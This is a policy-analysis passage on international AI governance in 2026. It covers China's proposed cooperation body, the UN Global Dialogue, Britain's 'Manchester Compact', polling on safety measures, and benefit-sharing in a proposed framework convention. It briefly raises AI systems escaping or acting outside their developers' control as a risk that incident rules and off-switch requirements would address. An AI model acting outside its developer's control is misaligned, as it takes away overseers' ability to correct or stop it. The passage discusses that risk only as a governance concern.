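China wants new institutions and a larger role for the United Nations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country and few African countries joined, and some experts at a meeting Tanner and colleagues describe dismissed it as mostly for show. A report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, calls for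 a UN-centred system of AI safety and equal access to the technology's development, and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Experts from several countries contributed, so it isn't an official Chinese position, but it lists Beijing's initiatives approvingly and shares their emphasis on balancing safety with development.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July and invited all 193 member states. The United States sent working-level officials. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the current mandate provides for no more after that. A separate scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report in Geneva, but Tanner and colleagues note that its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence. The UN can therefore offer governments a forum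 and a common set of facts, but it isn't drafting rules.

Britain has the most ambitious current plan. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
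- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("'Coalition of the willing' for AI"), summarising a Politico analysis, says that Burnham hopes to repeat Gordon Brown's success in bringing rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disputes inside the British government.

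Brown had the advantage of a crisis that had already happened. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. They also thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, ahead of any larger forum.

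Public opinion is almost absent from all this. Neither Burnham's announcement nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting cites a poll. Burnham came closest when he told a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained salience since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At the signing of the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need to build public confidence in the technology. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its dialogue, but the people who sent them are not a representative sample of the public. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues describe discussed negative attitudes to AI in Western countries, and some complained that few people were making the case for AI's benefits. They seem to have seen public worry more as a problem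 to solve than as a reason to regulate.

### Which measures have public support?

The table compares five measures that governments could adopt with what surveys show about support for them.

| Measure | Closest current proposal or agreement | Known public support | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety testing | Manchester Compact; audits under the White House Accord | 59% to 76% in nine rich countries in 2023 | China, India, Russia, Africa, Latin America |
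| Incident reporting | US–China channel; Manchester Compact | No multi-country figures | Almost everywhere |
| Human control | US–China statements; Manchester Compact | 92% of Germans want an off-switch; about 80% of Americans think it very important that their government keeps AI under human control | Most other countries, except for questions about worry or weapons |
| Limits on dangerous development | None among governments | 82% of likely US voters would bar AI smarter than humans until companies can control it, but support for a ban varies from 21% to 63% with the alternative offered | No comparable multi-country figures |
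| A pause or slowdown | None among governments | 45% to 51% in six Western countries; majorities in nearly all of 15 countries in another poll; about a third in two Chinese surveys | Russia, most of Africa and the Middle East, Chinese adults in general |

Testing has the best evidence behind it, but "independent" testing can mean different things. Under the Accord, companies arrange their own audits, while under a treaty the inspectors might come from a rival country. Someone who told Deltapoll they wanted independent experts could easily accept company-arranged audits and reject foreign inspectors.

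Governments have made some of their most concrete progress on incident reporting, but pollsters have hardly asked about it. The lack of polling probably doesn't matter much. A government can adopt an inexpensive, technical measure as long as few people object, and it is hard to see who would campaign against reporting accidents. Governments need more active support for measures that require voters to give something up.

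The US–China channel lets the two governments talk after an incident, but it doesn't require companies to report incidents to either of them. A reporting rule would also need a narrow definition of an incident. The World Internet Conference report puts the number of documented AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but many of these concerned matters such as privacy, and some of the increase may come from greater press attention. An agreement on catastrophic risk might cover only cases in which a system acted outside its developer's control or helped someone attempt mass killing. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have already coordinated their definitions, although two American states have much less reason to distrust each other than the United States and China do.

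Governments agree most widely on keeping AI under human control, and the limited polling suggests that the public would approve. A rule requiring human control of military AI is a reasonable place to start, because Americans and Chinese both rank autonomous killing last among military uses of AI. That rule would do little about a civilian system that escaped control, and nobody seems to have asked people in China or India whether companies should have to prove that they can switch such a system off.

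The evidence is weakest on the measures that would do most to prevent catastrophe. A limit that lifts once developers can show that a system is safe may be easier to negotiate than a pause, but pollsters have asked about it in far fewer countries. American support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered, so a government that proposed a strict limit could lose much of its public support to a rival politician who offered a milder one.

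### What would other countries want in return?

Once an agreement requires governments to give something up, they will again argue over what AI is good for, and those that hope AI will bring growth will ask for exemptions, technology or access to models. Negotiators on the pandemic agreement had a similar dispute over who would get the vaccines.

In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A limit on the most powerful systems could therefore leave other countries dependent on companies in these two, perhaps permanently. Those countries' concern about being left out seems reasonable.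 Brandt and Segal report that 68% of their experts expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors.

Publics might support their governments in this, since Indian and Chinese respondents had only a weak preference for safety over innovation in the conjoint experiment described earlier. China is unusual in being a leading AI power that also complains about its access to technology. It might well ask for advanced chips in return for accepting limits, and the United States restricted those chips further in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Sharing benefits conflicts directly with preventing danger here, because chips that run hospital software can also help train a dangerous model.

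One reply is that a narrow agreement can leave benefits aside. Bessent made this argument about the military deal, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". This approach works well when countries have to give up little that they want. Most countries also have no company building the most powerful models, so rules on testing and incident reporting would place almost no burden on them and might protect them from other countries' mistakes.

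The other reply is to share the benefits. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian research organisation, would have countries first sign a general treaty on shared aims and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. A country could sign one protocol without waiting for the rest. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with safety, partly because every society wants to avoid mass death, so agreement there "may be somewhat easier". The safety protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

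| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international restrictions |
| Manageable | A national licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until safeguards reduce the risk |

Other protocols could give poorer countries access to safe AI, use AI to produce public goods such as vaccines, and redistribute some of the income from AI. For example, AI companies might promise in advance to give away all profits above 1% of world economic output. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that such promises are easier to make before anyone has the money.

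Safety and benefits are harder to separate than the structure suggests. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose that the world accept global risks only where global benefits justify them, so a country's hopes for AI would affect which systems it considered too dangerous. Suppose experts agree that a planned system has a 1-in-3,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. A country that expects modest benefits might tolerate no more than 1 in 10,000, the usual limit for severe core damage at a nuclear plant, which would be a far smaller disaster. A country that expects AI to end poverty might accept 1 in 1,000. The two countries would disagree about whether to ban the system even though they agreed about the danger. Members of the joint laboratory would face a similar problem, because they would have to decide who gets what it produces.

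A country that signs the safety protocol first gives up its best means of bargaining for the other protocols. A country would therefore have good reason to demand all of them together, which would bring back the broad treaty that a narrow one was supposed to avoid.

Sharing benefits can still make a deal possible. Suppose a government values the growth its country would lose under a limit at 5 points and the added safety at 3, so it would refuse. If the country's participation were worth 4 points to the leading powers, they could offer it access to medical AI worth 2 points or more. They would still gain if providing that access meant giving up less than 4 points. But if the government saw no danger, it would want at least 5 points, and the deal might fail. Public fear could help even where it doesn't make people demand a treaty, because a government whose voters value protection can accept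 less in return.

The objection therefore applies strongly to limits on development but only weakly to testing, incident reporting and human control. Even limits on development wouldn't need every country's consent at first, since two countries have about 90% of the computing power of the largest machines. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group could begin, but want the rules to apply everywhere eventually. Getting every country to agree may become harder with time. More than half of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop the most advanced AI by 2035, and any of those states could then ask for something in return for holding back.
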